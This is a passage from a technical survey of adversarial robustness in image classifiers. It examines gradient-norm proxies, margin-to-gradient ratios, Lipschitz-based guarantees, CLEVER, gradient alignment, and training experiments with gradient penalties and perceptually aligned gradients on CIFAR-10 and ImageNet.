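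The $\ell_q$ norm is called the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm, and there is always some $\delta$ that reaches the limit. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its derivative, which lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|\nabla f\|_1$. This is the FGSM step, taken on the margin. Under an $\ell_2$ budget the best change points straight down the gradient, and under an $\ell_1$ budget the attacker spends everything on the pixel with the largest derivative. In each case the margin reaches zero at a budget of about

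$$\epsilon^\star \approx \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_q}$$

With several wrong classes, the estimate is the smallest of these ratios over all of them.

For the four-pixel model, the margin is 2.5 and the dual norms for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks are 13, 7 and 4. Dividing the margin by each norm gives estimates of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.63. All three are exact because the ReLU stays on until the attacker reaches the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) show in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the formula is exact for every linear classifier and every $\ell_p$ norm. Because the boundaries of networks bend, *DeepFool* (2015) turns the formula into an iterative attack that steps to the linearised boundary, then recomputes the step from the new point.

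*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that the dual norm matters only because the attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change. If noise moved each pixel by $\epsilon$ in a random direction, most of the effects on the margin would cancel, and the margin would typically change by $\epsilon\|\nabla f\|_2$ instead of $\epsilon\|\nabla f\|_1$. For a CIFAR-10 image whose derivatives all have the same size, that change is 55 times smaller. A model can therefore be very resistant to random noise and still have almost no resistance to an attack.

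### The threat model determines the norm

Suppose two linear classifiers with 100 features both have a margin of 1 at some input. Model A gives one feature a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Model B gives every feature a weight of 0.1.

| Attack limit | Dual norm of the gradient, A | Dual norm, B | Smallest successful change, A | Smallest successful change, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
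| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Model A is ten times as robust as model B when the attacker may change every feature a little. The order reverses under a sparse attack that changes one feature at a time by one unit, since a single change flips A's prediction and flipping B's takes ten. The Euclidean norm of the gradient, probably the most natural statistic to compute, is the same for both models. A proxy for $\ell_\infty$ robustness should therefore use the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, and a proxy for robustness to sparse attacks should use its largest absolute entry.

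The choice of gradient norm can matter little in trained image networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture and found an almost perfectly linear relation between the average $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms of their loss gradients, with the same slope for every training method. They suggest that the derivatives behave like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size, which would make the two norms proportional. This can't fully describe networks in general, because the ranking of CIFAR-10 models changes considerably from one attack norm to another in tests by Scionis and colleagues.

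The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grows with the size of the image. At initialisation, the standard recipe gives a neuron with $d$ inputs weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. The $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient is therefore about $d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$, while the $\ell_2$ norm stays near 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. The $\ell_1$ norm and the vulnerability to $\ell_\infty$ attacks both grew with $\sqrt{d}$, although accuracy did not change. Strong adversarial training removed the effect. Some of the difference in $\ell_1$ norm between high- and low-resolution networks therefore reflects real vulnerability. The $\ell_2$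 norm would not show it, because the growth is instead in the size of the allowed perturbation, where a fixed change per pixel has an $\ell_2$ length that increases with $\sqrt{d}$.

### Why the norm alone misleads

Many proposed statistics keep the denominator of the ratio and drop the margin. The usual justification is that, by the same argument as before, an attack of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|\nabla L\|_q$, so an attack should have little effect when the loss gradient is small.

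Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, one-step attacks or PGD. When networks had the same average loss-gradient norm, an attack could change the predicted class of about the same share of images, whichever training method was used. But the attack budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and first-order estimates work best for small changes. The networks also shared one architecture and one loss, so their logits probably didn't differ widely in scale.

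Multiplying all logits by a constant shows what can go wrong. Suppose a two-class model has a margin of 2 at some input, and the margin falls by 1 per unit of movement towards the boundary. Before rescaling, the probability of the correct class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.881$, and the loss gradient has length $(1-p) \times 1 = 0.119$.

| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Gradient of the margin | Gradient of the loss | Margin divided by its gradient |
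|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.119 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.00023 | 2 |

The decision boundary is the same in every row and the input is always 2 units away from it, but only the ratio correctly reflects this. Multiplying the logits by 5 would look like an enormous improvement in robustness if judged by the loss gradient, and like a setback if judged by the margin gradient. The loss gradient also shrinks when the logits become smaller, so it doesn't change in a consistent direction with the scale.

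In practice, too, a model's loss gradients can vanish without the model being robust. Croce and Hein studied a published CIFAR-10 defence whose loss gradient was zero at almost every pixel, because the model was so confident that the computer rounded the derivatives to zero. A loss-gradient proxy would have made this model look almost perfectly robust. A 100-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss was ineffective, but the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness after they divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which leaves every decision unchanged.

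*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) uses the same reasoning to explain why defensive distillation looked better than it was. One version divides the logits by a large temperature, which shrinks the gradients but also shrinks the gap between class probabilities that an attacker has to close. The other lowers the temperature towards zero, which makes predictions extremely confident but lets the steepest gradient grow without limit. Neither version increases the guaranteed distance.

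Even with the right numerator, using the loss in the ratio gives poor distance estimates. In the two-class example, an attack succeeds once the loss reaches $\log 2 = 0.693$. Dividing the remaining gap by the loss gradient gives an estimated distance of 2.2 for the smallest logits, 4.8 for the original ones and about 3,050 for the largest, although the true distance is 2 in all three cases. The margin is linear in the input here, but cross-entropy makes the loss curved, and more so as the logits grow.

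### Curvature

The first-order estimate ignores how the gradient changes on the way to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, work out what happens when the loss is quadratic near the input. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction flips, $g$ the loss gradient, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, with unit eigenvector $u$. Their bounds on the smallest successful change $r^\star$, measured in $\ell_2$, can be written with one function $D$ of a slope $s$:

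$$D(\|g\|) \le \|r^\star\| \le D(|g^\top u|), \qquad \text{where } D(s) = \frac{2c}{s + \sqrt{s^2 + 2\nu c}}$$

As $\nu$ goes to zero, the left side approaches the ratio $c/\|g\|$. With positive curvature, the left side is always smaller than this ratio. The two sides are equal when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, and the formula then gives the exact distance. The table uses $c = 1$.

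| Gradient length | Curvature $\nu$ | First-order estimate | Distance with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 100 | 0.70 |

Making the gradient 100 times smaller raises the first-order estimate by a factor of 100, but with the curvature held at 4, the real distance only grows from 0.50 to 0.70. It cannot exceed $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, which is 0.71 here, however small the gradient becomes. A very small gradient is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the function also stays nearly flat farther from the input.

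A ReLU network has no curvature in the strict sense, since its logits are linear within each region and its gradient jumps at the borders between regions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured how much the loss gradient changed over a small but finite step. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a few extra rounds of training on attacked images strongly reduced this measure of curvature.

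Their attack results for one CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 4/255, show how much this matters for a proxy. Before the extra training, accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Afterwards it was 61.0% and 56.9%. The improvement was therefore 23 points under FGSM and almost 57 under PGD. FGSM still ranks the two models correctly, but using it to predict accuracy under PGD would give an estimate about 4 points too high for the robust network and about 38 points too high for the standard one.

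### From an estimate to a guarantee

To turn the ratio into a guarantee, the gradient at $x$ has to give way to the largest gradient anywhere the attacker can go. The margin at $x + \delta$ equals the margin at $x$ plus the gradient's contribution along the straight path between them. Let $m_j$ be the margin over class $j$ alone, and let $K_j$ be the largest value that $\|\nabla m_j\|_q$ takes in a ball of radius $R$ around the input. $K_j$ is the local Lipschitz constant of that margin, the steepest slope it has anywhere in the ball. Applying Hölder's inequality at every point of the path, Hein and Andriushchenko prove that the decision cannot change as long as

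$$\|\delta\|_p < R \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p < \frac{m_j(x)}{K_j} \;\text{ for every other class } j$$

The radius is free, so an evaluator can choose the one that gives the largest guarantee.

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space also gives a guarantee, but usually a weak one. Hein and Andriushchenko note that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes abruptly between them. These abrupt changes alone determine the global constant, even though they may be far from any real image. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

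Finlay and Oberman propose a compromise that keeps the gradient at $x$ and adds an allowance for its error. They define $\omega(\epsilon)$ as the most that the linear approximation can understate the loss, over all inputs and all changes up to size $\epsilon$. With a loss equal to minus the margin, the prediction is safe up to $\epsilon$ whenever

$$\frac{f(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_q} \ge \epsilon$$

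A network is therefore robust if its margin is large, its gradient is small, and the error in its linear approximation is small. Gradient norms measure only the second of these conditions.

These constants are hard to calculate exactly. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that finding a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Finlay and Oberman estimate both $L$, the global constant, and $\omega$ from samples, after which each image needs one gradient and one forward pass. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the mean guaranteed $\ell_2$ distance was 0.006 with $L$ and 0 with $\omega$, while attacks found adversarial examples at a mean distance of 0.12. For a network adversarially trained at 8/255, the guaranteed distances were 0.18 with $L$ and 0.55 with $\omega$, and the attack distance was 0.74. When their five CIFAR-10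 networks are compared in pairs, each bound agrees with the attacks about which network is more robust in nine of the ten pairs. This is encouraging, though four of those pairs involve the same very fragile network.

Because the bound is estimated from samples, it can understate the true error, which is why Finlay and Oberman call it a heuristic measure. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255 on one network trained with a gradient penalty, the $\omega$ bound implied an error of at most 55.3%, but attacks produced an error of 58.7%. With $L$ in place of $\omega$, the $\ell_\infty$ bounds were vacuous because they allowed 100% error at every distance.

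Newer methods compute provable upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant instead of estimating it by sampling. *LiST* (2026) explains that these bounds provide a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks cannot. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares certified local constants with failure rates under $\ell_2$ PGD at matching radii, for one network trained conventionally and one trained with a penalty on its derivatives. The constants and failure rates agreed, but this is only one comparison between two networks.

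### What a stable gradient does show

As the four-pixel model showed, a prediction can be fragile even when the gradient is perfectly stable. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, however fragile its predictions are. For example, changing the constant term of either 100-feature classifier to reduce the margin from 1 to 0.001 makes it a thousand times more fragile but leaves its gradient just as stable.

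Stability does have a use here, which follows from the argument behind the guarantee. Suppose the margin's gradient changes by at most $S$, measured in the dual norm, within a radius $r$ of the input. In the direction of steepest descent, the margin falls at a rate of at least $\|\nabla f(x)\|_q - S$, and in no direction can it fall faster than $\|\nabla f(x)\|_q + S$. The smallest successful change therefore lies between two values:

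$$\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_q + S} \;\le\; \epsilon^\star \;\le\; \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_q - S}$$

provided that $S$ is smaller than the gradient's norm and the right-hand value is no larger than $r$. If the gradient changes by no more than 20% of its norm, the true distance is between 0.83 and 1.25 times the first-order estimate. For a linear model $S$ is zero and the estimate is exact, whatever its value.

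Gradient stability measures how far to trust the margin-to-gradient ratio, so it makes sense to report it alongside the ratio rather than use it alone as a robustness score. But random sampling may understate $S$, just as it may understate max-sensitivity.

### Linearized robustness and CLEVER

Two estimators keep the margin in the numerator. They differ in where they measure the gradient.

Linearized robustness is the plain $\ell_2$ ratio at the input itself, minimised over the competing classes. Etmann and colleagues prove that it equals the true distance when the network is linear in a ball that reaches the nearest boundary. They say this condition typically fails in practice. Even so, on 1,000 validation images each for a digit classifier and an ImageNet classifier, the estimate correlated closely with the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method for finding small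 $\ell_2$ changes. This directly supports using the ratio to rank inputs within one model. It remains unclear how much of the correlation came from the margin in the numerator, which can be computed without gradients.

CLEVER replaces the gradient at the input by an estimate of the steepest gradient nearby. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to approximate Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee for networks too large to analyse exactly. For one image and one wrong class, the procedure runs as follows:

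1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image.
2. Compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each point and keep the largest value.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is the one of the three possible limiting distributions for maxima that has a finite upper end.
5. Take that upper end as the local Lipschitz constant, divide the margin by it, and cap the result at 5.

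CLEVER differs from ordinary sampling in its fourth step, which uses the spread of the observed maxima to estimate how large the gradient could get. In a statistical test, the distribution used for this extrapolation was compatible with the maxima for nearly all images.

A good fit to the samples does not rule out rare steep spots that the samples miss. The problem is worse in high dimensions because nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, almost all points drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius 5 around the image lie more than 4.95 from it. But the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at an average distance of 0.195. CLEVER's estimate for that network was 0.072, so the sampled gradients were at least steep enough to keep the estimate below the attack's distance. In the $\ell_\infty$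 norm, the estimate was 0.002, compared with 0.018 for an iterated version of FGSM.

CLEVER scores were too high on some networks. A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of a successful attack, but on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the CLEVER score did so for 25% of images when the target was the least likely class. On one digit network, the average score was 3.31, while the average attack distance was 2.35. In these cases, the method must have underestimated the steepest gradient. These errors do not show how well CLEVER ranks models. Ian Goodfellow also objected that gradient masking can make its scores misleading.

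It also takes too much computation to serve as a quick proxy. With these settings, one image and one target class require 512,000 gradients, or about a million forward and backward passes. In the measurements by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack needed at most 7,566 passes per image.

The follow-up paper *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adds curvature to the score. It estimates the largest Hessian norm in the ball and uses a bound of the same form as the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. On a small CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, the original score for the least likely target class averaged 0.057 and the new one 0.051. The attack distance was 0.310, so adding curvature did not narrow the gap.

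### Alignment and robustness

Etmann and colleagues show how alignment, the length of the image's projection onto the gradient direction, relates to the margin, the distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the score is the inner product of the image and the weights, and the weights are the gradient. The margin and the alignment therefore both equal the score divided by the gradient's length.

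Networks have constant terms, called biases, in every layer. For a ReLU network, the margin over the nearest competing class splits exactly into two parts:

$$f(x) = \langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle + \beta(x)$$

where $\beta(x)$ adds up every bias times the derivative of the margin with respect to it. In the four-pixel model the only bias is the $-0.75$ inside the ReLU, the derivative is 4, and the split is $5.5 - 3 = 2.5$. Dividing by the gradient's length and applying the triangle inequality gives the main theorem,

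$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is the linearized robustness and $\alpha^\dagger$ the alignment computed from the margin. If a network has no biases, the last term is zero and the two quantities are equal. The more common alignment, which uses the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone, needs a further error term for the angle between the two gradients.

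The theorem gives an upper bound on robustness. A low alignment together with a small bias term shows that the linearised boundary is close, but a high alignment does not show that it is far away. In the four-pixel model, subtracting 2.49 from the margin leaves the gradient and the alignment of 0.79 unchanged, but reduces the margin to 0.01 and the distance to the boundary to 0.0014. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) cites the theorem as the formal link between alignment and robustness to argue for a new training method, but an upper bound does not imply that raising the alignment would make a network more robust.

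To test the link in practice, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 digit classifiers on MNIST and a series of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, all with a penalty on the loss gradient. The penalty weights ranged from 10 to 180,000 for MNIST and from $10^4$ to $10^7$ for ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images per model with three methods. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, whichever attack they used, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

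Across the individual images of an MNIST model, alignment and linearized robustness correlated strongly, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation for any model in the series. An alignment score might thus rank ImageNet models correctly and still be useless for finding the fragile images within one of them. Etmann and colleagues explain this statistically. On their ImageNet model, the inner product of the image and the normalised gradient was negative about as often as positive. The median alignment then measures how widely these products are spread over the whole test set, and that spread can grow with robustness even if the individual values mean little.

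The bias term accounts for most of the difference between the datasets. On ImageNet, the alignment's share of the theorem's right-hand side rose from below 0.55 in the least robust network to almost 0.85 in the most robust. The penalty apparently made these networks more like the linear model, in which alignment and robustness coincide, so the relation between the two became tighter as robustness increased. On MNIST, by contrast, the linear part made up nearly the whole margin until the median robustness reached about 2.4. Its share then dropped quickly to less than half, at about the point where the alignment levelled off. Because the size of the bias term varies between networks, two models with the same alignment can differ a good deal in robustness.

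The model-level result also rests on a narrow comparison, because the networks within each series differ only in penalty weight. Any quantity that changes steadily with that weight would correlate with robustness, possibly including clean accuracy. Etmann and colleagues call for tests with other ways of making networks robust.

Other theorems compare the gradient with a direction between classes instead of with the image, so they don't depend on which pixel value is defined as zero. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) studies a linear classifier for two overlapping Gaussian clouds and proves that robust training against $\ell_2$ attacks can bring the gradient closer to the direction between the two means. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020) proves a more general result for pairs of inputs. If the model is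 locally linear and the nearest boundaries are symmetric, the sum of the two inputs' robustness is proportional to how well the gradient aligns with the vector that connects them. The paper adds that the assumptions needed to extend this to a whole model are unlikely to hold exactly on complex datasets. None of these results covers the structural score in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, which compares edge maps of the image and the gradient, so the evidence for that score has to come from ranking experiments.

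## Training experiments that change the gradients and then measure robustness

Theory does not settle whether training a network to have small, image-like or stable gradients makes it robust. Researchers have tested this by adding a term to the training loss that encourages one of these properties, then attacking the trained network. If the data, architecture and training schedule stay the same, a rise in robust accuracy must come from the added term.

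### Penalising the size of the gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern et al., 2020) reports that Ross and Doshi-Velez used three attacks: FGSM, a targeted version of FGSM, and JSMA, which alters the pixels with the largest gradients. All three use gradients to choose how to change the input, so the penalty could have made them fail without moving the decision boundary.

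Finlay and Oberman dealt with this objection by adding other kinds of attack. Their training loss was

$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q^2$$

with the dual norm of the expected attack, so $q = 1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They ran four attacks on 1,000 test images and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. One of the four, the Boundary attack, needs no gradients. It starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. PGD came closest on most images, but one of the other attacks did better on a significant share of them, so PGD alone would have overstated robustness. Their results for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, with a ResNeXt-34 network, are given here as accuracy in per cent:

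| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

The stronger penalty nearly matches the best adversarial training at the small budget but falls 13 points short at the large one. This fits the first-order theory, in which the gradient at the image matters most for small changes. On ImageNet, an $\ell_2$ penalty raised a ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy (the correct class is among the five highest scores) from 9.8% to 47.2% at 2/255, but only from 1.1% to 4.1% at 8/255.

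Gradient penalties looked like a weaker substitute for adversarial training until Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, applied one to a Swin Transformer, a modern image network. They started from a pretrained network and trained it for 100 epochs on unmodified ImageNet images with the loss

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

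Here $\epsilon$ is 4/255 and $\sigma = 0.225$ is the number by which preprocessing divides the pixel values, so $\epsilon/\sigma$ is the attack budget on the scale the network receives. The product with the norm is the first-order estimate of how much an attack can raise the loss. AutoAttack gave these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
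| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

A network trained without attacked images thus reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, using five network passes per training batch instead of eight. A slightly heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. The penalised network had higher clean accuracy (77.74% against 69.81%).

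The penalised network's robustness does not appear to come from gradient masking, which is a concern because the training shrinks the gradients that most attacks follow. AutoAttack partly addresses this concern by including Square Attack, which does not use gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also attacked the penalised network with adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained one. If masking had protected the network, these transferred examples should have fooled it more often than examples made from its own gradients. But accuracy was higher against the transferred examples (63.59%) than against 100-step PGD on the network itself (54%). Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's other components raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02%.

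### Why the activation function matters

To reduce a gradient penalty, the training program must work out how the input gradient changes when the weights change. ReLU units make this hard. For example, at the input $x = 1$, the unit $f(x) = \max(0,\, wx - 1)$ has a derivative with respect to $x$ of 0 when the weight $w$ is below 1, and of $w$ when it is above. At $w = 0.99$ the penalty and its slope are both zero, so gradient descent cannot detect that raising $w$ to 1.01 would make the derivative jump to 1.01. Smooth activation functions such as GeLU and SiLU have roughly the same shape as ReLU but bend gradually, so the derivative grows smoothly and the penalty has a useful slope on both sides of $w = 1$.

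Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the activation function in a pretrained ResNet-50. They briefly fine-tuned each version to recover its accuracy, then trained each for 50 epochs with the same recipe. The figures are clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
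|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty and one point under adversarial training. With ReLU, training under the penalty failed, and clean accuracy collapsed too. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a ReLU network that did reach small gradients would be robust.

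Finlay and Oberman had trained ReLU networks successfully, though with a different method. They estimated the gradient's size from the change in the loss over a short step $h$ along a direction $d$ computed from the gradient:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x + hd) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

A finite step can cross the kinks of a ReLU network, so the estimate includes some changes in slope that the exact gradient misses. They argue that this error helps because it also penalises departures from the linear approximation. That may be why their ReLU networks trained well, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

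### Concentrating the gradient on edges

In a separate experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the direction of the gradient without constraining its size. They computed an edge map of each image by squaring and adding its horizontal and vertical derivatives, and rewarded cosine similarity between this map and the gradient of a class logit. The Swin Transformer trained this way kept 35% accuracy under AutoAttack, a little over 60% of the accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

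They then used 10,000 validation images to measure how closely the gradients of all four networks followed the edges. The saliency map in the table is the largest absolute class gradient at each pixel, and the correlations are between logarithms.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Edges and saliency map | Edges and loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
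| Edge alignment | 77 | 35 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Gradient penalty | 78 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 77 | 56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Both correlations separate the standard network from the other three. Among those three, the saliency-map correlation ranks the least robust network first and ties the other two. The loss-gradient correlation ranks them in the correct order, but the last two differ by only 0.001, while the standard deviation across images is about 0.16.

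Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gradient penalty, because the loss does not constrain the gradient's length, which may have fallen during training.

### Gradients that point towards another class

Gradients are perceptually aligned if following the gradient of a class makes an image look more like that class to a person. Adversarially trained networks have this property. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) aimed to produce it without any robust training. For every image and every class, their loss rewards cosine similarity between the gradient of that class's logit and a target gradient supplied in advance.

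Ganz and colleagues reject earlier distillation work as evidence because copying these targets from a robust network would make the argument circular. Three of their four sources of targets need no network. For these, the target is $r_y - x$, the direction from the image $x$ to a representative $r_y$ of class $y$. The representative can be an arbitrary training image of the class, the class mean, or the nearest training image of that class.

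The fourth source is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Such a model estimates the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image $x_t$, with or without a class label. Bayes' rule turns the difference into the gradient of a classifier:

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$$

The experiments used a medium noise level because heavy noise makes the gradient irrelevant to the image and light noise makes it visually meaningless. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

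| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target: one image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Target: class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Target: nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

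AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking alone is unlikely to explain these large gains. The gains also extend to other datasets. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images of higher resolution, the diffusion targets gave 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they raised robust accuracy from 2.37% to 25.21% under the $\ell_2$ attack and from zero to 5.50% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

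No robust classifier supplied the targets, but they could still have made the networks more robust. The vector $r_y - x$ is the gradient of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_y\|_2^2$. A network that matched these targets in both direction and length, everywhere and for every class, would assign each image to the class with the nearest representative. With one fixed representative per class, that classifier's boundaries are flat and lie midway between the representatives, which favours robustness regardless of how the gradients look to a person. The cosine loss ignores length and applies only at training images, so the real networks need not behave this way, but training on these targets encourages them to.

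The diffusion model was trained on noisy images, which raises a different concern. Finlay and Oberman recall an old result that training with Gaussian noise is equivalent to a squared $\ell_2$ penalty on the gradient, so the diffusion model's targets may bring some smoothness with them. The targets also seem to contain general knowledge about images. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, they raised clean accuracy from 80.51% to 85.75% and gave 61.02% robust accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack. The three simpler targets gave that transformer robust accuracy of at most 15.47% under the $\ell_2$ attack and 0.21% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

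The experiment also doesn't provide a proxy that an evaluator could compute for a new model, because Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye and say that no quantitative measure of it exists. They did find that giving the alignment term more weight made the gradients look more class-like and the network more robust.

### Gradients copied from a robust network

Noack and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a teacher. They smoothed its attribution maps with SmoothGrad and set weak values to zero. They then trained a new network to classify unmodified images while matching the direction of these maps and keeping the gradient of the correct logit small. They acknowledge that this is not a practical defence because it requires a network that is already robust.

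The controls make the study useful. For CIFAR-10, Noack and colleagues trained a large Wide ResNet with several kinds of target map and attacked it with 40-step PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ norm:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Maps from a standard network | 84.39 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
| Robust network's maps, pixels shuffled | 85.70 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
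| Penalty on the gradients of all logits, no maps | 85.41 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| Robust network's maps | 85.69 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
| The robust network itself | 90.34 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

Networks trained with shuffled maps still reach 29% accuracy at 4/255, although the maps have no visible structure. Most of that accuracy probably comes from the size penalty, which the method applies whatever the map. Intact maps from the robust network add another 17 points, so direction matters too. It is less clear whether direction matters because the maps are interpretable or because they hold information about how a robust network classifies. Noack and colleagues argue for interpretability because smoothed maps usually work better than raw gradients from the same teacher and occasionally produce a student more robust than the teacher. On MNIST at a budget of 0.25, for example, the student kept 41.22% accuracy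 and its teacher 32.07%. However, that teacher was trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, while the test used an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and the evaluation used PGD without a gradient-free check.

In two of their comparisons, the networks with smaller gradients were less robust, so selecting for small gradients would have favored the wrong networks. The penalty on all logits produced smaller gradients than map matching did on both datasets, but lower accuracy under every attack. In another MNIST experiment, they shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in the target maps. As the share rose, both the gradient norm and robust accuracy fell. These norms are of logit gradients and don't account for the margin, so the ratio of margin to gradient might have predicted robustness better.

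### Training for stable attributions

Attribution stability is a different training target, and whether it also improves prediction robustness depends largely on the distance used to compare attributions. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) used class activation maps in training. These coarse maps are computed from a network's last convolutional layer. The values for a class average to that class's logit, so the maps have the completeness property of IG up to a scaling factor, but they take much less computation.

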